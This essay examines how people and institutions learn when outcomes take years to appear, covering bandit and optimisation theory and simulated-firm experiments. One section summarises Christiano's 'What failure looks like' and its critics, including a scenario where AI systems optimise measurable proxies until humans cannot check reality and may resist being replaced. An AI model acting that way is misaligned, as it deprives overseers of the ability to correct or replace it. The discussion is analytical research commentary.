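# Scarce feedback cycles: learning, correction and trust when outcomes take years or generations

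## What is the argument about scarce feedback cycles?

In trial and error, a person acts, sees what happens, and adjusts. This takes little theory, but it does require results, which arrive at very different speeds. A programmer who changes a line of code can learn within minutes whether the program still runs, while a school board that changes how children learn to read must wait a dozen years or more to see how those children turn out when they leave school. The argument about scarce feedback cycles is that when results take ten or twenty years, a person or institution gets only a handful of attempts, which may be too few to arrive at anything good. In its recent form, the argument adds that artificial intelligence may greatly speed up learning where results come quickly, but hardly at all where they come slowly.

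A feedback cycle, or round, is one pass of acting, waiting for the result, and changing the next action because of it. For example, someone bakes a loaf, tastes it, and uses less salt the following Saturday. The delay is the time between the action and the outcome that matters, here the few hours from kneading to the first slice. Parallel trials are trials that begin before anyone knows how the others turned out, such as three loaves baked at once with different amounts of salt. They yield more data but still only one round, because the baker cannot use the first loaf to improve the third. The horizon is the length of time over which one counts an action's consequences. It is one evening for a baker who cares only about flavour, but decades for one who also cares what thirty years of salty bread do to the family's blood pressure. A lifetime of weekly baking allows only one round of feedback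 on blood pressure, perhaps two.

### Counting the rounds

The basic count is a division:

rounds = available time ÷ delay

ignoring any fraction left over. The table applies it to a career of 40 years and to an institution that lasts 100.

| Outcome | Delay | Rounds in 40 years | Rounds in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software test | 1 week | about 2,080 | about 5,200 |
| Result of a full schooling | 13 years | 3 | 7 |
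| Outcome in adult life | 20 years | 2 | 5 |

These figures overstate how many chances people in slow fields get to learn from results. They are calculated as if the next attempt begins the day the last result arrives, but a school district first has to debate the result, write a new curriculum and retrain its teachers. If that takes three years, each round lasts sixteen, and a 40-year career has room for two. Even with no gap between attempts, a 20-year delay means the second result arrives just as the person retires, so they can use only the first to correct their own work.

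The number of feedback cycles one person completes understates how much experience that person can draw on. A new teacher inherits what earlier teachers found out, and a field as a whole has been through more cycles than any of its members. This knowledge is useful only in a stable environment, where what worked in an earlier cycle still works in a later one. A finding about children who grew up with library books may not hold for children who grow up with chatbots.

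### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Some outcomes that people value appear only years after the actions that bring them about.
2. Trial and error can improve a practice only once a result has come in.
3. So only a few rounds fit into a working life or into the life of an institution.
4. Good designs usually take more rounds than that.
5. The available substitutes for the outcome, such as early indicators, forecasts and simulations, are imperfect.
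6. AI speeds up improvement most where results come quickly.
7. So the gap widens between how well people can pursue fast goals and how well they can pursue slow ones.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and "few rounds" follows from them by the division above. The argument depends much more on the claim that good designs need more rounds, which is much less secure. If a good reading curriculum usually came right at the second attempt, three rounds in a career would be plenty. The claim is plausible because people in fast fields go through hundreds of versions even with good theories and good tools. But they may do so partly because versions are quick and easy to make, so the habit is weak evidence about how many they needed.

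The premise about substitutes can be more or less true, and how true it is matters a lot. An early indicator is a quantity that someone measures soon after an action and uses in place of the final outcome, as a reading test at age seven might stand in for literacy at eighteen. A perfect indicator available after one year would give the teacher forty rounds instead of three and mostly remove the problem. A bad one would also give the teacher forty rounds, but the teacher would use them to improve the wrong thing.

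AI could widen the gap between fast and slow feedback cycles if it speeds up preparation but not waiting. In an illustrative example, a software team's round consists of six days of writing and one day of testing, while a school system's consists of one year of planning and thirteen of schooling. If AI made preparation ten times faster and left the waiting unchanged, the software round would shrink from 7 days to 1.6, giving the team more than four times as many rounds in the same period. The school round would shrink from 14 years to 13.1, giving about 7 per cent more rounds. Both would benefit, but the ratio between their round lengths would grow roughly fourfold. To change this, AI would have to shorten the wait itself, for instance by predicting adult outcomes well from early data. Such prediction is one of the substitutes in the fifth premise, so the case for a widening gap depends on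 how bad the substitutes are and on whether AI improves them.

### Christiano's version

*What failure looks like*, a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), is a well-known source for the idea that machine learning favours some goals over others. It describes two ways things could go badly if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators intend. Part I is titled "You get what you measure".

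Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search it for actions that lead him to vote for her. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice means asking whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants, and Christiano thinks trial and error cannot answer that question. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it would lead somewhere good. Data are still useful, but the helper also needs to understand how to learn from them. Christiano draws the same contrast in other cases, for example between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between increasing one's wealth on paper and increasing one's effective control over resources.

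People already find the measurable half of each pair easier to pursue. He argues that machine learning widens the gap because it allows a search through a huge number of strategies for whatever scores well. The rest of Part I describes where that leads. People build proxies, measurable stand-ins for the things they care about, such as profit for value to customers or complaints for public safety. For a while they notice when a proxy stops serving its purpose, and they patch it. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning and itself turns into trial and error against some measurable target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (Ben Pace, 2020) gives a more concrete picture, in which economic output, crime figures and life-satisfaction ratings all look excellent while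 the reality behind them gets worse and people can no longer check it.

Christiano writes that the persuader's techniques suit any goal that "can be easily measured over short time periods". This sets two conditions, ease of measurement and speed, and most of his examples are about ease of measurement. Part I doesn't give a delay in years or estimate how many attempts a good design takes. The argument about scarce rounds is about speed, and adds a calculation using the delay and the number of attempts. Support for Part I and objections to it therefore apply only partly to this argument.

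### Objections to Part I

One objection comes from history. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) recounts how George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US military, tried to plan his diet with the simplex algorithm, which he had invented in the late 1940s to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He collected the data and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. It prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. This precedent is reassuring because Dantzig applied a powerful new optimiser to a bad proxy, saw that the result was absurd, and stopped.

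Dantzig saw the problem as soon as he read the printout, though, and he got through several rounds before any harm was done. If the program had produced a plausible menu that damaged his heart over twenty-five years, he would presumably have eaten it. So the anecdote is some evidence against a general worry about measurable goals, but very little against a worry about goals whose results take years to appear.

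Another doubt is whether the catastrophe in Part I would be permanent. AI systems don't kill everyone in that scenario, so for it to last, something must prevent people from changing course once they notice the trouble. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, pointed out that the original post is unclear about what would prevent them, and proposed five mechanisms. Competition may force people to keep using a system they distrust. For example, a police chief may keep using a predictive algorithm despite knowing it is biased, because dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime rate and hurt the chief's career. Companies that profit from the systems may capture their regulators. It may be unclear whether things are going well or badly. Society may come to depend on the systems and lose the skills needed to do without them. The systems may also resist being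 replaced.

Clarke thinks competition, capture and ambiguity would lead people to put off a repair, and that dependence and resistance might prevent them from ever making one. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect the problem to be permanent. He was less convinced by the police example, because even after careful thought people might prefer a biased algorithm with lower crime and costs to human bias alone with higher crime and costs. Clarke accepted the point but added that each such choice could entrench the practice, so that it continues when the systems are more powerful and a bad proxy does more harm.

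The scarce-rounds argument does not require problems to be permanent. If a repair comes twenty years late, a person with a 40-year career has lost one of their two rounds of feedback. Ambiguity also matters more here than it does in Shah's argument. Until the slow results arrive, people have only the fast ones to judge by, and a system they have tuned to the fast results will look good on them.

Some readers have also doubted that narrow tools, trained on simple scores, could do the elaborate damage in the story. A commenter on Pace's summary replied that the systems in Part I were never supposed to be narrow or to lack goals of their own. That answers the doubt but raises another, because a system that understands the world broadly might not need to learn slow tasks by trial and error. Christiano and the researcher Richard Ngo have argued over whether training on quick tasks would carry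 over to slow ones.

None of the replies provides measurements. Part I is a story about mechanisms, and Clarke calls his own additions a best guess after about seventy hours of work. It seems fair to treat the widening gap as a reasoned conjecture.

### Slow outcomes and unmeasurable ones

Christiano's phrase covers both speed and ease of measurement, which are easy to confuse but call for different remedies. To tell the two problems apart, we can ask whether someone who waited long enough would know the answer. If a child learns to read by a new method, a clerk can look up in thirteen years whether the child finished school. It is hard to tell on the same afternoon whether a conversation left Bob wiser or merely persuaded, and it may be no easier a decade later.

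Christiano's pairs differ in whether waiting reveals the difference between the two items. Paper wealth looks like real control over resources until the owner tries to spend it. Waiting doesn't help with reported crime, because another twenty years of police reports will still omit the crimes that nobody reported. Bob's vote is hard to judge both because the effects of Alice's time in office take years to appear and because, even then, nobody can observe the society that her opponent would have produced, or say exactly how Bob should score the one he got.

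Waiting eventually shows whether a slow goal has been met, but it doesn't help with a goal that can't be measured. Unmeasurable goals need a better instrument, or some agreement about what is worth wanting, and a hundred extra rounds of feedback on the wrong measure would not help. When a goal is merely slow, people have to decide what to do before the result arrives, and they will live to use only a few such results.

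The two are not fully separate, because a long delay can itself make an outcome harder to interpret. Over twenty years a child changes schools, the family moves and the economy changes. The child's adult earnings can then be measured, but it is hard to tell how much of them the reading method caused. A comparison group of similar children who learned by the old method solves much of this problem, if somebody set one up at the start.

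## How much can be learned from a handful of rounds?

A school district that waits thirteen years for each result gets three rounds in an administrator's 40-year career, but it can run many trials in each round. If it has enough schools, it can try nine reading programmes at once about as easily as one. Whether the extra trials make up for having so few rounds depends on what the district is looking for.

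### Trials and rounds

Suppose daily reading practice works only above some minimum between 0 and 140 minutes, and the district wants to find that minimum. In each trial, one group of children practises for a fixed time every day, and thirteen years later the district learns, without error, whether that was enough. The district can run at most 27 trials.

If the district runs all 27 trials at once, it tests practice lengths five minutes apart, and the minimum lies between the longest practice that failed and the shortest that worked. If it runs three rounds of nine, the first round divides the range into ten parts, the second divides the part that contains the minimum into ten, and the third does the same again. If it runs the trials one after another, it tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time and discards half.

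| Plan for 27 trials | The range shrinks | Uncertainty left | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 28-fold | 5 minutes | 13 years |
| Three rounds of nine | 1,000-fold | 8.4 seconds | 39 years |
| One after another | 2^27-fold (about 134 million) | 0.00006 seconds | 351 years |

In general, P trials in each of R rounds shrink the range by a factor of

(P + 1)^R

An extra trial in every round raises the base slightly, while an extra round raises the exponent. To match 27 consecutive trials in only three rounds, the district would need 511 trials per round, or 1,533 in total. In a single round it would need 134 million. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) proves that a similar trade-off between rounds and trials applies to searching along a line for a point where a function is nearly flat. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm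 of the required precision divided by log(P + 1), and no method, even a randomised one, improves on this by more than a constant factor.

The example flatters rounds, though. No school timetable needs more precision than five minutes, so the district could stop after the first round.

### Overlapping trials

The district could also start a new trial every year instead of waiting thirteen years for each one to finish. The first result would arrive in year 13 and another every year after that, giving about 27 results by year 40 instead of three. But those results would come from only about three generations of design. The designers of the first thirteen trials would have no results to go on, those of the next thirteen could learn from the first group, and only the last one or two trials to finish could build on what the second group found.

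Overlap is still worth having because bad luck distorts an average of 27 results less than an average of three. The district can also act immediately on a surprise in year 14, whereas a district working in separate rounds would have to wait until year 26 to start anything new.

### How often does a try succeed?

Some searches are closer to guessing. If each try has the same chance p of success, whatever happens to the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

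1 − (1 − p)^N

If an event has a 10 per cent chance of occurring on each independent try, the chance that it occurs at least once in four tries is 34 per cent, and it takes 22 tries to raise that to 90 per cent. Four tries would give a 94 per cent chance if the probability per try were 50 per cent, and an 8 per cent chance if it were 2 per cent.

The calculation assumes that nobody uses one result to improve the next try, so the tries could all happen at once. Twenty-two districts that each tested a different programme would have the same 90 per cent chance of success in a single round, provided they could recognise the success. Successive rounds help when people learn enough from early results to raise p for later tries.

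For social programmes, p may be low. The sociologist Peter Rossi reviewed two decades of American evaluations and proposed an "iron law" that the best advance estimate of a large social programme's measured effect is zero. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, added a "stainless steel law" that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. Motivated people often sign up for a programme and would have done well anyway, and a randomised experiment avoids crediting the programme with their success. He traced the failures to wrong ideas about what causes the problem or how to act on the cause, and to poor delivery.

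An average effect of zero doesn't mean p is zero, because helpful and harmful programmes can cancel out. Rossi called his law "somewhat spongy" and listed exceptions, including old-age pensions with Medicare, family planning clinics, and psychotherapy, which left patients about a third of a standard deviation better off than untreated people. Under his "zinc law", only programmes likely to fail get evaluated, because people don't test the ones that obviously work. If that is even partly true, evaluations make p look lower than it is. He gave no overall success rate, and his evidence is now about forty years old, so p = 0.1 is only an illustration.

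The value of p also depends on what counts as success. Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?* replies to Megan Stevenson's essay arguing that most criminal justice reforms have little lasting effect in rigorous tests. The reply accepts this but cites reforms that do seem to work, such as sending police to crime hot spots, improving street lighting, and providing summer jobs for young people. It argues that a 5 or 10 per cent improvement is worth having because small gains compound.

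Large gains from compounding take many rounds. Three successive improvements of 10 per cent raise the starting value by 33 per cent, while forty multiply it by about 45. A city can partly make up for having few rounds by running different reforms at the same time, such as better lighting and summer jobs. Fast feedback doesn't guarantee success, though. According to Vital City, two-thirds of businesses fail within ten years, even though their owners can check the profits all the time.

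### When a few rounds are enough

The best reason to think a handful of rounds may be plenty comes from the mathematics of bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and has to find the best one while losing as little as possible. Doctors face the same problem with two treatments whose merits they don't yet know.

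Let T be the total number of patients. Regret is the total benefit that patients lose compared with a world in which all of them had received the better treatment. If that treatment gives an average patient Δ more benefit than the other, then

regret = Δ × number of patients who received the worse treatment

In a batched bandit problem, a doctor treats patients in M batches and sees results only between batches. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied a simple strategy. The doctor splits the first batch evenly between two treatments. If one is clearly better, everyone from then on receives it. If not, the doctor splits a much larger next batch evenly too. Everyone in the last batch receives whichever treatment has the better average so far, because no later patients could benefit from further experiments.

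The worst case is a Δ large enough to matter but small enough to be hard to detect. In that case, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, regret grows as

T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

The table shows what this means for a million patients. The figures give only a rough scale because of the omitted factors.

| Batches (M) | Exponent of T | Worst-case regret for a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
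| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | about 1,250 |
| One per patient | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Since the doctor never uses the results of the last batch, four batches give three rounds of feedback. Those three rounds reduce regret from a million to about 1,600. Using all 999,996 remaining possible batches as well would reduce it only to 1,000.

The number of batches the doctor needs for near-optimal worst-case regret grows very slowly, as log log T, where T is the number of patients. In the version by Perchet and colleagues, it is about 2.8 for a thousand patients, 3.8 for a million and 4.8 for a trillion, so squaring the number of patients adds one batch. In their example, a medical trial in which each outcome takes six months to appear would last a year and a half with their batch sizes. A standard algorithm that revises its choices more often could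 use as many as 56 batches, which would take 28 years.

*Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) notes that a log log T result for this kind of problem dates to 2013. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis from two options to any fixed number in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*. They showed that log log T batches are both necessary and sufficient, and that choosing the batch sizes along the way hardly helps.

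They also found a harm that the worst-case analysis doesn't show. When one treatment is far better than the other, a doctor who saw every result immediately would notice after a few patients, so very few would get the worse treatment. A doctor with few batches has to finish the whole first batch, with half of it on the worse treatment. To do nearly as well as the immediate learner on these easy problems too, the doctor needs a number of batches that grows roughly as log T, where T is the number of patients. For a million patients, that is about 14. With fewer batches, the harm falls on patients in the early ones.

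Three conditions matter here. There must be many patients whose results are independent of one another, the better treatment must stay better from the first batch to the last, and the doctor must know all the options at the start. A district choosing between two existing reading methods, with thousands of classrooms, comes close to meeting the first and third conditions. It may well need no more than three rounds. But those rounds take 39 years, and it is much less clear that the better method will still be better at the end.

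The harm from instability depends on the delay. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses learners who must keep making decisions while earlier results are still outstanding, like the district with its yearly trials. In a stable environment, the delay adds regret at most proportional to the largest number of results outstanding at once. For yearly decisions and a 13-year delay, that is roughly the regret from making thirteen decisions without feedback, and the district incurs it only once. Thirteen decisions would be trivial over a thousand years, but they are about a third of all the decisions made over forty.

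If conditions can change in any way, the delay multiplies regret instead. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of a learner and give each new decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a result. The district would need thirteen copies, and each would make about three decisions in 40 years. Suppose one learner with immediate feedback has a regret of √n after n decisions, or 6.3 after 40. Thirteen copies would together have a regret of up to 13 × √(40/13), or about 23.

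This is an upper limit, and they didn't know whether it could be lowered when the learner sees only the outcome of its own choice. The intuition is that if conditions change every thirteen years, each result is out of date by the time anyone can use it.

### Searching among designs

Curriculum designers choose from many possible versions. A reading programme with 20 yes-or-no features has 2^20 of them, a little over a million. In the analysis by Gao and colleagues, worst-case regret grows as √(KT) with K options, so for a million versions (K) and a million children (T) it is about a million, no better than learning nothing. The designers need to use results from a few versions to work out which others are worth trying.

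For some problems of this kind, parallel trials are almost useless. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, considered a design with n adjustable features and a score to minimise. The score is convex, so a designer can't get stuck at a version that beats all similar versions but isn't the best overall. The designer may test many versions in each round, up to any fixed power of n. In the worst case, this is no faster than testing one version per round, at least until the number of rounds approaches roughly the cube root of n. The gap in score between the designer's version and the best one shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

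The proof uses objective functions that depend only on the most serious fault in a design. As long as the first fault is there, it hides the second, and more tests in the same round don't help because almost all of them run into the first fault. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a similar explanation, that each round reveals just one more hidden direction. Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, proved similar limits for a wider range of problems, and Liu did so for some functions that do have false bottoms. So although many extra trials could make up for fewer rounds in the search for the right amount of reading practice, that result applies to a single scale. With enough features, even an enormous number of extra trials may not make up for the loss of one round.

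A reading programme probably has a little of this structure. If the children can't decode words, the district won't find out whether the stories are too hard for them. But mathematicians designed these cases to be as hard as possible, and Balkanski and Singer mention easier ones. Parallel trials help when there are few features, and in certain selection problems where each additional item adds less than the one before, which people can solve well in about log n rounds. It is hard to say where school curricula fall between these extremes.

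In *Searching for the Devil in the Details* (2016), Sara Nadel and Lant Pritchett draw on Nadel's experience with a firm she had founded in Peru to test job seekers' skills for employers. She found that small details, such as whether an advertisement carried the employer's name or her firm's, had large effects on how many people turned up. They call a design space rugged when small changes in design produce large changes in results.

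In one simulation, a job agency has six ways of attracting applicants and six ways of selecting them, which makes 36 designs. Each month the agency uses its methods on a pool of 1,000 people, and success is the share of them who end up in a job that suits both them and the employer. Two strategies start from the same random design and have 24 months to improve it.

| | Monthly search | Yearly trials |
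|---|---|---|
| Chances to change the design | 24 | 2 |
| Alternative design | Any of the others, at random | A neighbouring option for one feature |
| Rule for switching | The alternative did better | The alternative did significantly better |
| Average success at the end | 14.9% | 12.2% |

These are averages over 1,000 artificial worlds. A random design had a success rate of 10.2 per cent and the best design 15.7 per cent, so the monthly search's lead over the yearly search was about half of the possible improvement. The yearly search was also less reliable, with final results that varied 1.64 times as much. In a much smoother design space, the monthly search's lead fell to about a third of the possible improvement. More randomness in the hiring process also reduced the lead, because a monthly searcher sometimes abandons a good design after one unlucky month.

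Nadel and Pritchett anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the simulation against trials. They answered that real trials often keep a design fixed for a year or more, that evaluations test fewer than two treatments on average, and that it is telling if trials lose so easily in a simulation. The first two points support the realism of the comparison, but they don't show why trials did worse, because the two strategies differ in how widely they search and in their rule for switching as well as in the number of rounds.

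The monthly searcher picks every alternative at random and never uses a result to decide what to try next. An agency with enough applicants could test the same two dozen designs side by side in a single month, keep the best one, and probably do about as well. So the simulation is better evidence for trying many different designs than for having many rounds. A district with only three rounds should probably use each one to test very different programmes instead of slight variations on one. It couldn't copy the monthly search anyway, because the simulated agency learns at the end of each month whether its placements worked out, which the paper acknowledges would take longer in reality.

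There is some evidence that education is rugged. Nadel and Pritchett cite a review of primary school trials in developing countries, in which the average effects of eleven types of programme, such as computers or teaching materials, differed by at most 0.16 standard deviations. Among the computer programmes alone, effects ranged from a loss of 0.58 to a gain of 0.45. In one Indian study, computer lessons raised learning by nearly 0.3 standard deviations when held after school, but lowered it by 0.58 when held during school hours. Knowing only that "computers work" therefore does little to help a district predict the effect of its own programme.

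### One shared environment

To learn more from each round, a district needs trials that don't affect one another. Thousands of classrooms can provide thousands of trials of a reading method because what happens in one classroom has little effect on the rest. But suppose a school teaches bookkeeping to 500 pupils, who then earn more as adults than their former classmates. If the whole country did the same, there would be far more bookkeepers than employers need, and the advantage might disappear. The results for the 500 pupils couldn't show this, and the national programme that would show it is only one trial, even with millions of children taking part.

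Often the children share only part of what affects them, such as the economy they graduate into. If the results of any two children have a correlation of ρ, then n children provide as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, a million children count as about twenty, and with a correlation of 1 they count as one. A comparison group helps with influences that affect both groups equally, such as a recession, but once everyone has adopted a practice there is no comparison group left.

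The batched bandit results are much less reassuring in that case, because they depend on a large number of independent patients. The search for the right amount of reading practice would also be less precise. If a country could find the minimum only by having all its children practise for the same time, each round would contain one trial. Three rounds would then cut the range to an eighth, leaving 17.5 minutes of uncertainty after 39 years.

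## Do people and organisations learn worse when results come late?

The reading district always knew which programme had produced which result. People rarely know this, because they keep acting while they wait. A head teacher whose pupils do well this summer might credit the reading scheme she bought four years ago, the deputy she hired last year or the extra exam practice she ordered in April. Computer scientists call working out which action led to a result the credit assignment problem. If people are bad at solving it, a long delay gives them fewer rounds of feedback and also leads them to learn the wrong things from the rounds they get.

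### Simulated learners

Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated organisations that learn from delayed results. In each period an organisation takes one of three actions. Its payoff depends on its current action and its actions in the previous K periods, where K is the length of the delay. The best strategy is to invest for K periods in a row, which pays nothing, and harvest in the next.

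The organisation starts with no theory of farming. It keeps a score for every action after every possible recent history, and updates the scores as payoffs come in. Since there are 3^K histories, each extra period of delay triples the number it has to tell apart. For the third and fourth columns of the table, Rahmandad tuned the learning rule separately for each delay, to give the organisations their best chance. For the last column, he used a much longer run and, during its first 60 per cent, made them choose at random among actions they had already tried.

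| Delay (K) | Histories to tell apart | Periods until performance settled | Found the best strategy | Found it after long exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 9 | 97 | 30% | 97% |
| 3 | 27 | 252 | 5.5% | 97% |
| 4 | 81 | 870 | 2.5% | 96% |
| 5 | 243 | 2,690 | 2.3% | 89% |
| 6 | 729 | 9,065 | 1.3% | 84% |

Most organisations with a long delay settled on a poor strategy. An organisation that invests once or twice and sees no payoff gives investing a low score, so it seldom invests for long enough to learn how large the payoff is. It then repeats another cycle that happened to pay off early. Exploring for a long time mostly solves this, but with a delay of six the organisations had to explore for 14,400 periods, or 1,200 years if a period is a month.

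The explosive growth depends on how little the learner knows. Someone who has heard that investments take six months to pay off can test that one sequence and ignore the other 728 histories. With a delay of four, organisations that Rahmandad gave correct scores at the start settled after 343 periods instead of 1,830. However, *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* simulated learners looking for treasure in a labyrinth and found that those with only a few correct clues could do worse than those with none, because they overvalued the steps that led to a clue and neglected better routes.

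Old knowledge can also hinder learning. In another of Rahmandad's simulations, the payoffs changed halfway through, and the organisations did worse under the new payoffs than under the old ones. Making them explore as freely as beginners hardly helped, because they kept returning to the habits that had worked before.

### Misjudging the delay

All these learners at least kept track of their past actions. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) studies learners who are wrong about how long results take. The figures below come from the 2002 conference version, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*.

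A factory manager divides workers' time among production, maintenance and improving the process. Output is highest when the most important activity gets half the time, the next a third and the least important a sixth. There is only one peak, so a manager who keeps adjusting the mix to raise output can't get stuck on a lower one. A manager who picks a mix at random and never changes it averages 74.5 per cent of the maximum output.

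Each simulated manager uses one of four learning rules for 240 periods, or twenty years if a period is a month. The last column of the table comes from 3,000 further simulations, in which the true delay of the most important activity and the manager's belief about that delay each varied between 0 and 16 months.

| Rule | What the manager does | Share of best output with no delay | Points lost per month of misjudgement |
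|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Gives more time to whatever mix came before high output | 93.8% | 0.7 |
| Myopic search | Tries a slightly different mix and keeps it if output improves | 97.4% | 1.2 |
| Correlation | Gives more time to activities that have risen and fallen with output | 99.8% | 1.8 |
| Regression | Knows the correct formula and estimates its numbers from all past data | 99.7% | 2.6 |

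When the most important activity took a long time to affect output and the managers believed it did so immediately, all four rules eventually did worse than the random mix. This happened to the regression rule even though it used the correct formula, because it matched each month's output to the wrong month's decisions.

The managers also often stopped looking for anything better. Rahmandad and colleagues explain this with the example of a manager who expects a process improvement to pay off within three months when it takes a year. Output falls at first because workers are spending hours on the improvement instead of on production. It still hasn't recovered after three months, so the manager gives up and pushes everyone to produce more, and output rises. He also cuts maintenance until machines start to break down, then eases off slightly. Any change he then tries makes things worse, so he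 concludes that he has found the right balance.

Rahmandad and colleagues doubt that even a sensible manager would find it easy to question the three months, since nothing in his results shows that the timing is wrong. Economists took decades to agree on the length of the delays in capital investment, even though they had far more data than one factory has.

In the 2009 paper's simulation, all four rules reliably found the best mix when the managers judged the delay correctly. This is encouraging for anyone who knows how long their results take, as a school district roughly does. But the simulated manager sees output every month and, even with a 16-month delay, has more than 200 usable results by the end. The simulation is therefore evidence about the effects of misjudging the delay, and provides little evidence about how well someone learns from only three results, even if they understand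 the timing perfectly.

### People in charge of simulated firms

Real people also drift towards whatever brings quick rewards. Rahmandad and Gary (2023), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, put people in charge of a simulated service firm. A 2018 conference version, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, gives the details of one experiment. The researchers recruited 859 people online. A third of them passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and 249 of those completed the task attentively.

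Each participant ran the firm four times, for 24 simulated quarters each time, and decided every quarter how much to pay staff and how to organise their work. The firm could do fairly well on a "Low Road", with cheap labour and simple tasks. The "High Road", with better pay and more skilled teamwork, was 50 per cent more profitable, but it cost money before it brought any in. The researchers randomly assigned participants to short or long delays, and to profits with or without random noise. At the end, participants chose a final strategy and had a financial incentive to pick the best one for the long run.

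Participants with long delays chose strategies closer to the Low Road and earned lower profits. Impatience for money is an unlikely explanation, since they were rewarded for long-run performance. Noise also lowered profits when delays were short, but its effect was only about a seventh as large when delays were long, perhaps because there was less useful feedback for it to distort. Individual differences were still large, with delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together accounting for only 7 per cent of the variation in performance.

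The published paper adds a second experiment and finds the drift among experienced managers too. Delay and uncertainty also made people stick to the strategy they had believed in beforehand. Managers were more confident in those beliefs, so they did worse than the general participants when the simulated firm didn't work as they expected. Delays may therefore make people who start with the same beliefs more alike, although Rahmandad's earlier simulation had suggested that delays would make organisations more varied, because different early accidents sent them down different paths. If most firms do the same thing in an industry where results come late, they may simply have started with the same beliefs, so this is weak evidence that they have learned it works.

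More practice doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Paich and Sterman's *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), people managed a simulated market repeatedly. Their average results improved, but complicated feedback harmed their performance as much as before. Diehl's *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989) had people control a stock while their own actions disturbed it, and varied the strength and delay of the disturbance. According to *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, participants in Diehl and Sterman's fuller 1995 study struggled even with complete information about the task and high pay for good performance. Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec's *What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?* (2021) also found that people did badly with complete information, and traced this to behavioural difficulties.

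These laboratory tasks are short, and a real manager can consult colleagues, read the trade press or hire someone experienced. But Repenning and Sterman saw something similar in their fieldwork at a manufacturing company. Managers pressed workers to produce more, and output rose but later fell short again. The managers came to believe the workers were lazy and process improvement was useless.

### Which experts can trust their experience?

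In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition if two conditions hold. The situation must contain fairly reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right. Kahneman and Klein had seemed likely to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions are often excellent.

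Chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein, drawing on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, contrasted them with stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and college admissions officers, whose judgement benefits much less from experience.

Delay explains only some of these failures. A stockbroker sees prices change by the second, but the prices contain few patterns that anyone can learn. An admissions officer waits four years to see whether a student graduates, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Faster results would shorten the officer's wait but would still cover only the students who were admitted.

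One person can also be expert in the parts of a job that give quick feedback and a novice in the parts where feedback is slow. Kahneman's later book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) gives the example of psychotherapists. They see at once how a patient reacts to a remark, so they can become very good at finding the right words. But they seldom find out how the patient is doing years later, so they may never learn which treatment suits which patient. Teachers are probably in a similar position. After twenty years, a teacher may be superb at holding a class's attention but have little idea which lessons made any difference to the pupils as adults. Their obvious skill can make the rest of their judgement look equally reliable when it isn't.

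Feedback can also mislead when it comes quickly. The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), called learning environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is missing or misleading. He told the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands, and so gave patients the disease he was predicting, which made each new case seem to confirm his skill. He got his results within weeks, but to discover his mistake he needed to compare them with results from patients he hadn't touched.

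Environments with slow feedback are often "wicked", meaning that the feedback is missing or misleading, because people lose track of cases and much else changes before the result arrives. A comparison group set up at the start can prevent this, but no individual teacher could develop an intuition from three results.

### Organisations with almost no cases

Some organisations have to prepare for events they have seen once or never. An airline may go decades without a fatal crash, and an army may go a generation without a war. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz described how such organisations try to learn more from the little history they have.

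Organisations that have few outcomes to learn from study a single event in great detail, and ask people with different jobs and interests to interpret it. They also count events that nearly happened, as airlines do when pilots report near-collisions, and work through imaginary histories, such as war games. These methods let them learn long before a second crash or war.
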